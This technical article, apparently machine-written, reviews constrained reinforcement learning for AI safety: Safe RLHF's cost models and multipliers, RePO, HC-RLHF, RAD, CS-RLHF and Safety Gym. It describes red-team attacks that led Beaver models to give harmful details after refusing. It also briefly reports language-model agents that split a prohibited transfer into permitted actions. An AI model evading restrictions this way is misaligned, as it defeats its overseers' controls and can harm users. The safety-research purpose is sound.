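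Because the rule changes the logarithm of the multiplier $\lambda$, it multiplies $\lambda$ by a positive factor instead of adding to it, so $\lambda$ can never become negative. Suppose the average cost is 2 above the limit and $\alpha$ is 0.04, the value in the second and third rounds. One update raises a multiplier of 4 to 5.51 and a multiplier of 1 to 1.08, but a multiplier of 0.1 only to 0.101. The rule therefore changes a large multiplier much more than a small one. After a long period within the limit, the multiplier may be very small, and it would take many updates to grow back if the policy became more harmful.

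The reward and cost models stay frozen throughout this stage. The policy can change its responses to lower the cost, but the cost model does not learn from those new responses until the next round.

### Three rounds of data

Dai and colleagues warn that long training against the same frozen networks can easily lead to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps improving while the quality it stands for gets worse. To guard against this, they repeated the whole procedure three times. In each round, they also compared versions of the policy from different points in training and chose one that had learned enough without showing signs of over-optimisation. They based this choice on a small human evaluation and on scoring models trained on data from all rounds.

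1. *Attack.* Before the second and third rounds, researchers tried to provoke harmful responses from the latest model and added successful prompts to the collection.
2. *Annotation.* The latest model answered the prompts, and annotators labelled and ranked its responses.
3. *Scoring models.* The team trained a reward model and a cost model on the new data.
4. *Reinforcement learning.* The policy trained against these two models, with the model from the previous round as its reference.

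The three resulting policies are Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. The data changed considerably from one round to the next.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Prompts from attacks on the latest model | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Pairs of responses | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Pairs with two harmful responses | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Pairs with one harmful response | 15% | 18% | 11% |
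| Cost model: correct safety labels | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |
| Cost model: correct harmlessness rankings | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |

The attacks exposed weaknesses that the original prompts had not revealed. Beaver-v1 sometimes refused a request and then gave the harmful details. It also declined to judge people by race when asked directly, but could be led to write a Python program that rated government officials by race. Beaver-v2 denied that restricting access to education was beneficial, but would list the advantages on request. The researchers counted that list as harmful, and Beaver-v3 refused to write it. Some teachers would set the same question as an essay topic, so whether the list counts as harmful depends on the standards the annotators and researchers chose.

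The cost model's accuracy on safety labels fell by about ten points after the first round, and the later figures are harder to interpret because harmful responses became rare. About half of the responses in the first round's pairs were harmful, so an accuracy of 95.62% is impressive. In the third round, only about 11% were harmful. A model that called every response safe would be right about 89% of the time on data with that mix, so the third-round accuracy of 85.88% means little unless the test set contained a larger share of harmful responses. A separate cost model, trained and tested on evenly balanced data from all three rounds, predicted 85.83% of safety labels and 70.44% of rankings correctly, which is better evidence that the method still worked on the later data.

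Each round took about two weeks of annotation and a week of quality control, followed by 10 to 20 hours of training. The annotations cost about $70,000 in total and the training equipment about $120,000.

### Results on Alpaca-7B

Annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Because people assigned these labels, the drop can't be explained only by the policy learning to get low scores from the cost model.

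The evaluation was still similar to the training in other ways. The project's own annotators labelled the responses, and the prompts covered the same 14 categories and included a tenth of the prompts from each attack phase. The result is strong evidence that the policy learned what this team meant by "safe", but much weaker evidence about how other people would judge its responses or how it would respond to new kinds of attack.

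Dai and colleagues also compared the models with each other. Evaluators saw two models' responses to the same prompt and chose the more helpful one and the more harmless one. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings. Elo is a form of the Bradley-Terry model, and on its usual scale a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. The table shows Beaver-v3's lead over Alpaca-7B and the share of comparisons it would be expected to win.

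| | Lead, human evaluators | Expected wins | Lead, GPT-4 as evaluator | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 363.86 | 89% | 244.91 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | 237.98 | 80% | 268.31 | 82% |

GPT-4 and the human evaluators both found large gains in helpfulness and harmlessness. Dai and colleagues call the two sets of results almost consistent, although the human evaluators found a larger gain in helpfulness and GPT-4 found a slightly larger one in harmlessness. GPT-4's harmlessness scores also take helpfulness into account, because under its instructions a response that already avoided every category of harm should also try to provide more helpful information.

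The safety constraint left much room for helpfulness to improve, partly because of the starting model. Alpaca-7B had learned to follow instructions from examples but had no training on human preferences, so it could improve in both helpfulness and safety. The multiplier on the cost also helped, because it shrinks once the average cost is below the limit, and the policy then trains mostly on the reward. The first two rounds mainly reduced harm, and by the third the policy was already fairly safe. In that round, responses scored higher on reward while most of them remained harmless. A large fixed weight on the cost would have kept pushing for safer responses, for example through more refusals.

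### What did the learned cost contribute?

Unlike ordinary RLHF, Safe RLHF has annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately, trains its cost model on both rankings and labels, and adjusts the multiplier during training. Dai and colleagues tested these parts by replacing them with alternatives. They used GPT-4 to compare each resulting model with Alpaca-7B and chose the stopping point for every method in the same way.

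The first alternative used the same reward and cost models but subtracted a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights for the cost. Training with weights of 0.01 and 0.5 improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, while weights of 5, 10 and 100 improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but these improved less than the Safe RLHF model.

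All the models trained against the same learned cost, so this comparison is about the multiplier. Training with a fixed weight doesn't use the cost's zero point, because it doesn't compare the average cost with a limit.

The experiment leaves open whether a fixed weight could have worked, because Dai and colleagues tested none between 2 and 5. In the delivery-car example, a fixed fine failed because at the critical value every mixture of the two routes scored the same. The drift penalty in RLHF removes such ties, because different mixtures are at different distances from the reference model. In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight should therefore lead to a policy much like the one reached with a multiplier. The practical advantage of the multiplier is that it finds a suitable weight in a single run and can change it as the policy improves.

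**A plain safety classifier.** The second alternative kept the multiplier but replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only to separate safe responses from harmful ones. Harmlessness improved much less than with the cost model, which is the most direct evidence that the rankings are useful. A classifier learns to estimate whether a response is harmful, not how harmful it is. If a policy replaces detailed instructions for a crime with a vague insult, the classifier's score might barely change, because the response may still be clearly harmful. A cost model trained on rankings can give the insult a lower cost, which rewards the policy for the improvement.

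Ji and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a smaller version of their dataset. They trained a separate classifier for each of the 14 categories and used either the highest or the average of the 14 probabilities as the cost. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model to Alpaca-7B.

| Source of the training signal | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF: cost model with rankings and labels | 85.57% | 82.57% |
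| Highest probability from 14 classifiers | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Average probability from 14 classifiers | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| One combined preference for helpfulness and harmlessness | 65.07% | 68.64% |

Averaging the classifiers' probabilities over the 14 categories did worse than taking the maximum. Ji and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of categories in which a response is harmful does not measure how severe the harm is. For example, a response that is certain to be harmful in one category and harmless in the other 13 has a maximum of 1 but an average of only 0.07. The classifiers' costs also differ from the cost model's in scale, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 while the cost model's scores can be negative. The gap between their results may therefore not come entirely from the rankings.

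**A single combined preference.** For the third alternative, annotators judged the same first-round responses but gave only one overall preference per pair, as in ordinary RLHF. The resulting model became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. In the table above, Ji and colleagues' version shows a similar pattern for harmlessness but has the lowest helpfulness of the four.

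Separate judgements also made the annotators more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% of the time on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one combined preference. In quality checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the combined ones. The benefit is less clear in the larger BeaverTails dataset, where annotators also ranked the two qualities separately but agreed on only 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, about the same as for the combined preference. Different batches of data may explain the difference, but the benefit of separate rankings does not appear to be large in every dataset. Annotators agreed much more often on safety labels, which a combined preference does not provide.

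In all of these experiments, the training signal came from a model trained on annotators' judgements. None used a hand-written cost, such as a list of forbidden phrases or a rule that counts certain kinds of instruction, so the paper does not compare the two sources of cost. A list of phrases would probably have missed the Python program that rated officials by race, but nobody measured how much harm such a list would have prevented or how much it would have reduced helpfulness. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that, when the cost comes from annotators, a network trained on both rankings and labels works better than a classifier, and an adjustable multiplier works better than the fixed weights the team tried.

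### What later work kept

These results date from 2023 and concern single-turn conversations with a seven-billion-parameter model. Dai and colleagues noted that their base model was already behind the state of the art when the paper appeared. Later researchers have questioned how well this cost model measures harm. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless extended the design to models that take images as well as text.

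Safe RLHF-V keeps separate preferences for helpfulness and safety, a cost model with a ranking term and a label term, and a Lagrange multiplier. The cost model's loss adds a number $k$ that sets the weight of the label term relative to the ranking term. In the 2023 version, both terms had a fixed weight of one.

The labels changed more. The new dataset has 20 categories of harm and a grade of minor, moderate or severe for each harmful exchange. Ji and colleagues introduced the grades because annotators often focused on different parts of an image and gave inconsistent verdicts when they could choose only "safe" or "harmful". Previously, severity affected the cost only through rankings. In describing how they annotated responses, they also cite evidence that GPT-4o matches human annotators, which suggests that a model supplied at least some of the judgements.

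The Safe RLHF tests also indicate how much data a learned cost needs. With 5,000 preference pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly, but the cost model ranked only 54.5% correctly, barely better than chance. The cost model's ranking accuracy rose to 76.6% with 10,000 pairs and 80.4% with 30,000, when its accuracy on safety labels was 89.7%. Harm was therefore harder to learn than helpfulness from a small sample, and most of the improvement in ranking came between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs.

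Ji and colleagues found that the ordinary update could make the multiplier so large that the model collapsed, so they set an upper bound on it. In the training run they describe, the multiplier quickly rose to this bound and stayed there while the policy became safer. It then moved up and down as the average cost hovered around its limit, and finally fell to zero.

They also repeated the comparison with fixed penalty weights. On Qwen2-VL-7B, one of their three base models, the results depended heavily on the chosen weight, and extreme values produced gibberish. When the model was trained with an adjustable multiplier, GPT-4o rated it above the original in about 70% of comparisons for both helpfulness and safety, whatever the multiplier's starting value. This supports the 2023 finding with a different model and new data.

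On the team's own test set, GPT-4o preferred the Safe RLHF-V version of another base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, to the original in 57.9% of comparisons for safety and 77.0% for helpfulness. A version trained with PPO on the safety preferences alone did better on safety, winning 95.7% of those comparisons. A constrained method should score lower on safety than this, because its objective does not reward reducing the cost further once the average is within the limit. The Safe RLHF-V baselines did not include a hand-written cost either.

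## What does it mean that the safety limit was met?

A robot in Safety Gym and a language model in Safe RLHF both meet their safety limits when an average stays at or below a set number. For the robot, this is the average number of unsafe steps. For the language model, it is the average of scores that can be positive or negative, and this average can be low even when many of the responses are harmful.

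### Counts and signed scores

When each step has a cost of 0 or 1, the average cost per step is the fraction of steps that are unsafe. Meeting Safety Gym's limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode therefore means that at most 2.5% of steps are unsafe on average.

The limit applies to the average, so a single episode can exceed it. A robot that has no unsafe steps in nine episodes and 250 in a tenth meets the limit exactly. Because no episode can cost less than zero, at most one episode in ten can have 250 or more unsafe steps.

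The learned cost in Safe RLHF has no such floor, because safe responses can get negative costs of any size. Dai and colleagues relaxed their requirement by limiting the average cost instead of the cost of every response, and they intended the adjustable limit to control the probability of a harmful response. But an average of positive and negative costs does not determine that probability.

Suppose a policy writes ten responses. Nine are safe with a cost of −10 each, and one is harmful with a cost of 20. The average cost is (−90 + 20) / 10 = −7, so the policy meets both a limit of 0 and the limit of −3 from the later rounds of Safe RLHF. If the harmful responses are close to the border, with costs just above zero, and safe ones still cost −10, the policy can meet the limit of −3 even when 69% of its responses are harmful.

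Training can also lower the average cost in ways that make little difference to safety. Lowering a response's cost from −10 to −12 counts the same in the Lagrangian objective as lowering one from 1 to −1, because both reduce the total by two points. Under the Bradley-Terry reading of the scores, the first change reduces the chance of a harmful label from 0.005% to 0.0006%, and the second reduces it from 73% to 27%.

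With a 0/1 cost, the same ten responses would have an average cost of 0.1, which breaks any limit below 0.1, and making the nine safe responses safer could not lower it. This difference comes from the scale of the cost, not from whether it was hand-written or learned. A designer could write a signed cost by hand, and researchers could turn a learned cost into a 0/1 cost by counting every positive score as 1 and all others as 0. The average would then be the fraction of responses that the network scores as harmful, but replacing a very harmful response with a mildly harmful one would not reduce it.

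Annotators found that 2.45% of Beaver-v3's responses were harmful. This frequency is useful, but nobody could have calculated it just from knowing that the average cost was below −3.

### RePO: a penalty on each harmful response

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation". They call a policy expected safe if its average cost is at most zero, and critically safe if every response has a cost of at most zero. Their method, RePO, aims for critical safety by replacing each response's cost with a rectified cost,

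$$\{C\}^+ = \max(C, 0).$$

Every safe response now has a cost of zero, however negative its original score was. In the example above, the rectified costs are nine zeros and a 20, so the average is 2. The average can reach zero only if no response is harmful.

RePO splits each batch of responses by the sign of their cost. It trains on reward alone for the safe responses and on a weighted mix of reward and cost for the harmful ones. After each batch, the weight on the cost rises in proportion to the average rectified cost, up to a maximum. The weight never falls, so it is not a Lagrange multiplier. Peng and colleagues chose this design because the standard theory of the Lagrangian method requires some policy to be strictly below the limit, and a rectified average cannot go below zero.

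The comparison of RePO with Safe RLHF used two starting models and the cost model that Dai and colleagues had released. This cost model supplied both the training signal and the test scores, and GPT-4 provided a separate evaluation.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
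| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Instruction examples only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF reached an average cost of −6.92, well within the limit of zero, yet the same cost model scored almost a quarter of the responses as harmful. RePO reduced that share to under 9%. It also raised the average reward by 0.16 points, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it by 1.20. The Llama comparison is more informative than the one on Alpaca-7B because Peng and colleagues trained both Llama versions themselves. For Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already trained.

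Peng and colleagues started training from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were harmful. Training with the ordinary constraint did not make it safer, because the constraint was already met. Training with the rectified cost reduced the number of harmful responses.

In theory, the rectified problem is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe, but 4% to 9% of the trained policies' responses still had positive costs. One reason is that the weight is capped, so a large enough gain in reward can outweigh the penalty. Even with better training, a language model normally gives every possible string at least a tiny probability, so it can always produce a harmful response if it samples freely. Peng and colleagues describe the search for a critically safe model as "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)". In practice, RePO prevents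 safe responses from offsetting the cost of unsafe ones.

### HC-RLHF: confidence about the average

A policy can also appear to meet the limit by chance, because researchers estimate its average cost from a finite number of responses and the true average may be higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a two-part method called HC-RLHF.

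1. *Pessimistic training.* The policy trains under the constraint that the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation stays at or below the limit. This leaves a margin, so the policy is more likely to pass the test that follows.
2. *Safety test.* The finished policy answers prompts that the researchers held back from training. They compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost and release the policy only if the bound is at or below the limit. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found".

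With $m$ test responses, an average cost $\bar{C}$ and a standard deviation $s$, the bound is

$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the accepted risk of error $\delta$. The guarantee is that the method returns a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit with probability at most $\delta$.

The guarantee still allows safe responses to offset harmful ones. If a policy gave 4,000 test responses in the same proportions as the earlier example, with nine at −10 for each one at 20, the average would be −7 and the standard deviation 9. For $\delta = 0.1$, $t$ is about 1.28, so the bound is −7 + 0.18 = −6.82. The policy would easily pass a test with a limit of 0, even though 400 of the responses were harmful.

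Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with a limit of 0 and $\delta = 0.1$. It never returned a policy whose average cost exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen about 4% of the time, so the result modestly supports the guarantee. In a separate comparison on Llama3.2-3B, they trained one policy with Safe RLHF and one with HC-RLHF at each of five limits. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. They acknowledge that single runs cannot establish a failure rate.

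The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for thousands of responses. It also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, but Chittepu and colleagues point out that harmful prompts may become more common after release, or users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

Another problem is that the proof does not address the cost model's zero point. HC-RLHF trains this model on harmlessness rankings alone, without the safety labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF can therefore give high confidence that the average cost is below zero without showing that zero separates safe responses from harmful ones.

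### RAD: the whole distribution of costs

*Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance* (RAD) compares all the costs of the trained policy with all those of the reference model. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) bases this comparison on first-order stochastic dominance. The trained policy is safer in this sense if, for every cost level, it is no more likely than the reference model to exceed that level. With ten responses from each, one can sort both lists of costs and check that every cost on the trained policy's list is at or below the cost in the same position on the reference model's list.

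Two lists often fail to be ordered in this way, so training uses a weaker condition:

$$\int_0^1 \max\bigl(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\bigr)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

Here $Q(q)$ is the cost at position $q$ in the sorted list, where $q$ runs from 0 for the lowest cost to 1 for the highest, and $\kappa$ is the improvement the designer requires. The formula adds up the positions where the trained policy has improved and leaves out those where it has become worse.

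Suppose the reference model's ten costs are nine 0s and a 10, and the trained policy's are nine −10s and a 20. Nine positions have improved by 10 points, an average improvement of 9 over all ten. The worst response has deteriorated by 10 points, an average deterioration of 1. The policy satisfies the condition for any $\kappa$ up to 9, although the cost of its worst response has doubled.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average cost falls by at least $\kappa$ minus the average deterioration. This guarantees the full improvement of $\kappa$ only if no position gets worse. They report that deterioration typically approaches zero by the end of training, but the training condition does not enforce this. Even full dominance only compares the trained policy with the reference model, so if that model is often harmful, the trained policy may be too.

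RAD can also give some positions more weight than others. If only the worst tenth of responses counts, the policy in the example shows no improvement and fails the condition for any positive $\kappa$. The average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst responses is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Other versions increase the weight gradually towards the high-cost end of the list.

Chittepu and colleagues trained several versions on Qwen2.5-3B with $\kappa = 10$ and compared them with Safe RLHF at a limit of −10. The cost model scored responses to prompts from BeaverTails. GPT-4o-mini compared the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that were not used in training. All figures are averages over three training runs.

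| Version | Safe responses, by cost model | HarmBench: wins / ties / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| A single position in the list | 88% | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| Worst share only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| Exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD consistently produces more safe responses than Safe RLHF, but its equal-weight and single-position versions produced fewer safe responses on average. The improvement seems to come from the emphasis on costly responses. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, yet more of its responses were safe, so a lower average cost can go with more harmful responses in trained models as well as in invented examples. The reward model scored the CVaR version as less helpful than Safe RLHF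 and the version with exponential weights as about equally helpful. On HarmBench, the CVaR version's lead was smaller than the variation between training runs.

### Cost, weight and limit

RePO, HC-RLHF and RAD change the safety requirement but not the learned cost. Other methods keep a limit on the average cost but change how the penalty weight is set. Descriptions of such methods can be confusing because "fixed" may refer to the cost function, the penalty weight or the limit, and a method can fix any of these without fixing the others.

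| Method | Cost function | Weight on the cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fine for each collision | Hand-written | Fixed | None |
| PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym | Hand-written | Adjusted during training | 25 per episode |
| Safe RLHF | Learned | Adjusted during training | 0, later −3 |
| LARA | Learned | Calibrated, then fixed | Chosen in advance |
| CS-RLHF | Learned | Fixed | Chosen in advance |

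A "fixed cost function" normally means a hand-written one. A learned cost model also stays fixed while the policy trains against it, but what it penalizes comes from annotators' judgements.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes LARA, which leaves the language model unchanged. LARA estimates the weight on cost from a small set of prompts, then uses "reward minus weight times cost" to choose among several candidate responses. As in Safe RLHF, the safety requirement limits the average cost.

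They also confirm that a fixed weight can work alongside a penalty for drifting from the reference model. With that penalty, each weight has exactly one best policy, and the best policy's average cost never rises as the weight increases. If some policy's average cost is strictly below the limit and the limit has any effect, some weight makes the best policy meet the limit exactly.

### CS-RLHF: a fixed weight on the excess

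CS-RLHF, or Certifiable Safe RLHF, makes a fixed weight work without relying on a drift penalty. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, apply the penalty only to the part of the average cost that exceeds the limit:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The weight $\lambda$ stays constant throughout training. The cost comes from a classifier that they trained on labels of safe and harmful responses.

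In the delivery car example, the limit is 0.1 collisions per trip, and the best policy takes the fast route on one third of trips. The table compares an ordinary fine of 20 per collision with a fine of 20 on the excess over the limit.

| Share of trips on the fast route | Collisions per trip | Reward | After ordinary fine | After fine on the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
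| One third | 0.1 | 7.33 | 5.33 | 7.33 |
| One half | 0.15 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| All | 0.3 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The car does best by never taking the fast route under the ordinary fine, but under the fine on the excess it does best when the fast route's share is exactly one third. Up to that share, the fast route adds reward without any fine. Beyond it, raising the share adds reward at a rate of 4 and fines at a rate of $0.3\lambda$, so the car stops at one third whenever $\lambda$ is above 13.3. The designer now only has to set $\lambda$ above the critical value instead of matching it exactly.

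The designer still needs a rough idea of that value. With a weight of 10, the car would earn 8 after fines by always taking the fast route, more than the 7.33 from the best permitted policy. A very high weight seems safe, since in theory it doesn't reduce the reward of a policy that is within the limit.

When Pandit and colleagues used a fixed weight of 30, every response met their safety threshold, but many became much less helpful. One likely reason is that training estimates the average cost from small batches. Even when the policy is exactly at the limit, some batches will exceed it by chance, and a large weight then pushes the policy further below the limit than necessary.

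Their Theorem 4.1 gives a general guarantee for rewards between $-R$ and $R$. If $\lambda \ge R/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated excess over the limit, the best policy under the rectified objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, and its average cost exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$.

The constant $R/\epsilon$ appears to be too small by a factor of two. A policy that exceeds the limit by more than $\epsilon$ has a penalty of more than $R$, so its total score is below zero. The proof concludes that this policy can't be the best under the rectified objective, because it assumes that the best permitted policy, which has no penalty, scores at least zero. But rewards range from $-R$ to $R$, so the permitted policy may score as low as $-R$. To rule out the violation in every case, the penalty has to cover the full range of rewards, which requires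 $\lambda \ge 2R/\epsilon$.

A variation on the car example confirms this. The fast route now earns 10 and causes 0.9 collisions per trip, the slow route earns −10 and causes none, and the limit is 0. Here $R$ is 10, so for a tolerated excess of 0.5, the theorem gives a weight of 20. At that weight, always taking the fast route scores 10 − 18 = −8 and always taking the slow route scores −10, so the car takes the fast route and exceeds the limit by 0.9. At a weight of 40, the fast route scores −26 and the car takes the slow one.

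The correction doesn't change the idea of the theorem, but it makes the required weights, which were already impractical, even larger. If rewards ran from −10 to 10, a weight of 30 would guarantee only that the excess is at most 0.67, on a cost scale from 0 to 1. Pandit and colleagues say they use a moderate weight in practice and do not use the value of $R$. Their experiments therefore test the rectified penalty but not the certified bound. Human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF for harmlessness, by 677 comparisons to 455 with 40 ties. Because the two methods also had different cost models, this result does not show how much the penalty contributed.

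CS-RLHF rectifies the average cost, whereas RePO rectifies the cost of each response. CS-RLHF therefore still lets low-cost responses offset high-cost ones, even though its costs cannot be negative. Pandit and colleagues use a cost of 0.5 to separate safe responses from harmful ones. If the limit were also 0.5, a policy could meet it with half of its responses at a cost of 1 and the other half at 0. They chose the average because they expected a requirement on every response to make training brittle.

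### Guarantees about scores

Each of these guarantees applies to the output of a cost function. In the RePO experiments, the cost model scored 91.46% of the Llama policy's responses as safe, while GPT-4 judged 68.60% safe. Some of this gap may be due to the prompts, which were partly different in the GPT-4 evaluation. Changing the constraint cannot correct a wrong score. If a cost model gives a dangerous answer a cost of −10, RePO treats the answer as safe, HC-RLHF counts it towards passing the test, and RAD may count it as an improvement.

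Hand-written costs have the same limitation. In Safety Gym's easier Goal tasks, for example, hitting a vase adds nothing to the cost. But an engineer can find that omission by reading the list of costs, whereas someone can find the corresponding error in a learned cost model only by coming across a response that the network scores wrongly.

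## When does a hand-written cost miss the harm it stands for?

In Safety Gym's easier Goal tasks, there is one vase among the hazards, and hitting it adds no cost. A policy that avoided every hazard but drove into the vase in every episode would have a total cost of zero, the best possible result. The easier Push tasks contain a pillar that the robot can also hit without adding any cost.

The exemptions were deliberate. Ray and colleagues mention both in their list of tasks, and hitting vases or pillars does add to the cost in the harder versions. The vase still shows how an omission works. Neither the reward nor the cost depends on it, so training gives the policy no reason to go round it, even with a better algorithm.

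A hand-written cost represents a harm correctly only if the list of harms is complete, the simulator records what each harm depends on, each harm depends only on the current step, the total harm is the sum of the separate harms, and people would accept the limit. A policy can meet its limit exactly even when any of these assumptions is false.

### The list of harms is complete

A hand-written cost for driving can miss harm because it has many things to cover. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews the reward functions in 19 publications on self-driving cars and develops checks that also apply to costs. It lists eight things that matter in driving: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects outside the car. Common safety measures such as miles per collision cover only two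 of these, because they combine distance driven with a count of one bad event. Training on such a measure does not penalize a policy for doing badly on the other six.

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, argue that costs are hard to write because a designer would need "anticipation of all possible unsafe behaviors". This is a more serious problem for a robot in a home, which meets pets, medicines, candles and new things the family buys, than for one in a fenced-off part of a warehouse, which meets so few kinds of object that an engineer can consider each one.

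A written list is at least easy to amend. In Safety Gym, the user decides whether each kind of object adds to the cost, so the user can protect the vase by changing the settings and retraining. But somebody has to notice the omission first, often because the robot has already broken something. That may be acceptable for a vase, but it is a poor way to discover that the list left out a harm to a person.

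### The simulator records what the harm depends on

A hand-written cost is a formula, so it can only count harm that its inputs measure. Knox and colleagues describe a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. The passenger is briefly afraid, not knowing whether the driver has seen the danger, but the car stops in good time. A simulator would record the speed, distance and braking force, but not the fear, and a cost for collisions would be zero.

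A designer could limit how hard the car brakes, or how close it comes to an obstacle before it slows down. Either rule would prevent some frightening moments but also forbid some harmless ones, because passengers differ in what frightens them. Knox and colleagues consider asking passengers to rate each trip, but note that ratings are biased and that asking every time may be too disruptive. They also suggest observing whether people use the service again, which, like ratings, would replace the hand-written rule with evidence from passengers.

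A hand-written cost sometimes omits information about the harm that the simulator records. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the simplest safety term in driving research is a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. A car that misses a cyclist by a hand's width therefore scores the same as one that leaves plenty of room. The simulator records both distances, so a designer can fix this by adding a penalty for passing too close. The designer can't do the same for a passenger's fear, because the simulator doesn't record it.

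### The harm depends only on the current step

An ordinary cost function scores the current state and action and ignores how the system got there. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, argue that this fails whenever the state description omits something that matters for safety. They add that people find it hard to score each step but easier to recognise an unsafe pattern in a whole run.

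In one task, an agent controls the air conditioning in a building with a server room. The room may exceed a certain temperature for one step, but not for two or more in a row. Suppose a designer assigns a cost of 1 to every step above that temperature.

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total cost | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | hot | fine | hot | fine | hot | 3 | Yes |
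| B | fine | hot | hot | fine | fine | 2 | No |

Run B, the forbidden run, has a lower cost than run A, so any limit that permits run A also permits run B. Changing the cost of a hot step doesn't help, because run A still has more hot steps than run B.

Low and Kumar tested nine tasks with rules of this kind. In three, simulated walking and hopping robots had to keep a moving average of their speed below a threshold. For the Walker robot, the average covered the last 50 steps. In four others, a ball or a car could spend at most three of the past 20 steps (15%) outside a safe zone, and in two of these it also had to obey a speed limit. The remaining two were the air-conditioning task and a navigation problem in which the agent could spend at most one step of the whole run in a dangerous area.

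The agents did not receive these rules. Low and Kumar collected about 400,000 runs per task from an agent trained on reward alone and labelled each run safe or unsafe. They used these runs to train a recurrent neural network, which processes a run one step at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps. At each step, the network outputs the probability that the step is safe given the past. The product of these probabilities is the estimated probability that the whole run is safe, so a single step with a probability of 0.01 is enough to mark the run as unsafe. The network classified 97% to 99% of runs correctly.

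Low and Kumar then used a Lagrange multiplier to train the policy to earn reward while keeping at least 90% of its runs safe. The policy also received the network's summary of the past as an input. They checked the results against the true rules rather than the network's own scores, using 100 test runs at a time and ten training seeds. They report that the policies became safe and still earned good rewards, while the agent without a safety requirement earned more but broke the rules. Without the summary of the past, the policy did worse on three of the robot tasks but fairly well on most of the others. They suggest that the current state often contains hints about what came before.

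These experiments give only indirect support to the argument against step-by-step costs. Low and Kumar did not train any agent on an ordinary step-by-step cost, so the results don't show how much worse such an agent would have done. Their safety labels also came from a short script, which could itself be used as a hand-written cost if the cost function and the policy can both remember the past. The server-room rule requires memory only of whether the previous step was too hot, and the Walker rule requires memory of the last 50 speeds. Quint and colleagues' automata, which detect forbidden sequences of moves, add memory to a written cost in this way. The experiments therefore show that some costs need memory, but not that those costs have to be learned.

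Memory helps only if the designer knows which pattern to look for. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes language-model agents that carried out a prohibited transfer by splitting it into permitted actions. Nobody had trained these agents on a cost, but a cost that checks each action separately would also miss a transfer split up this way.

### Separate harms add up

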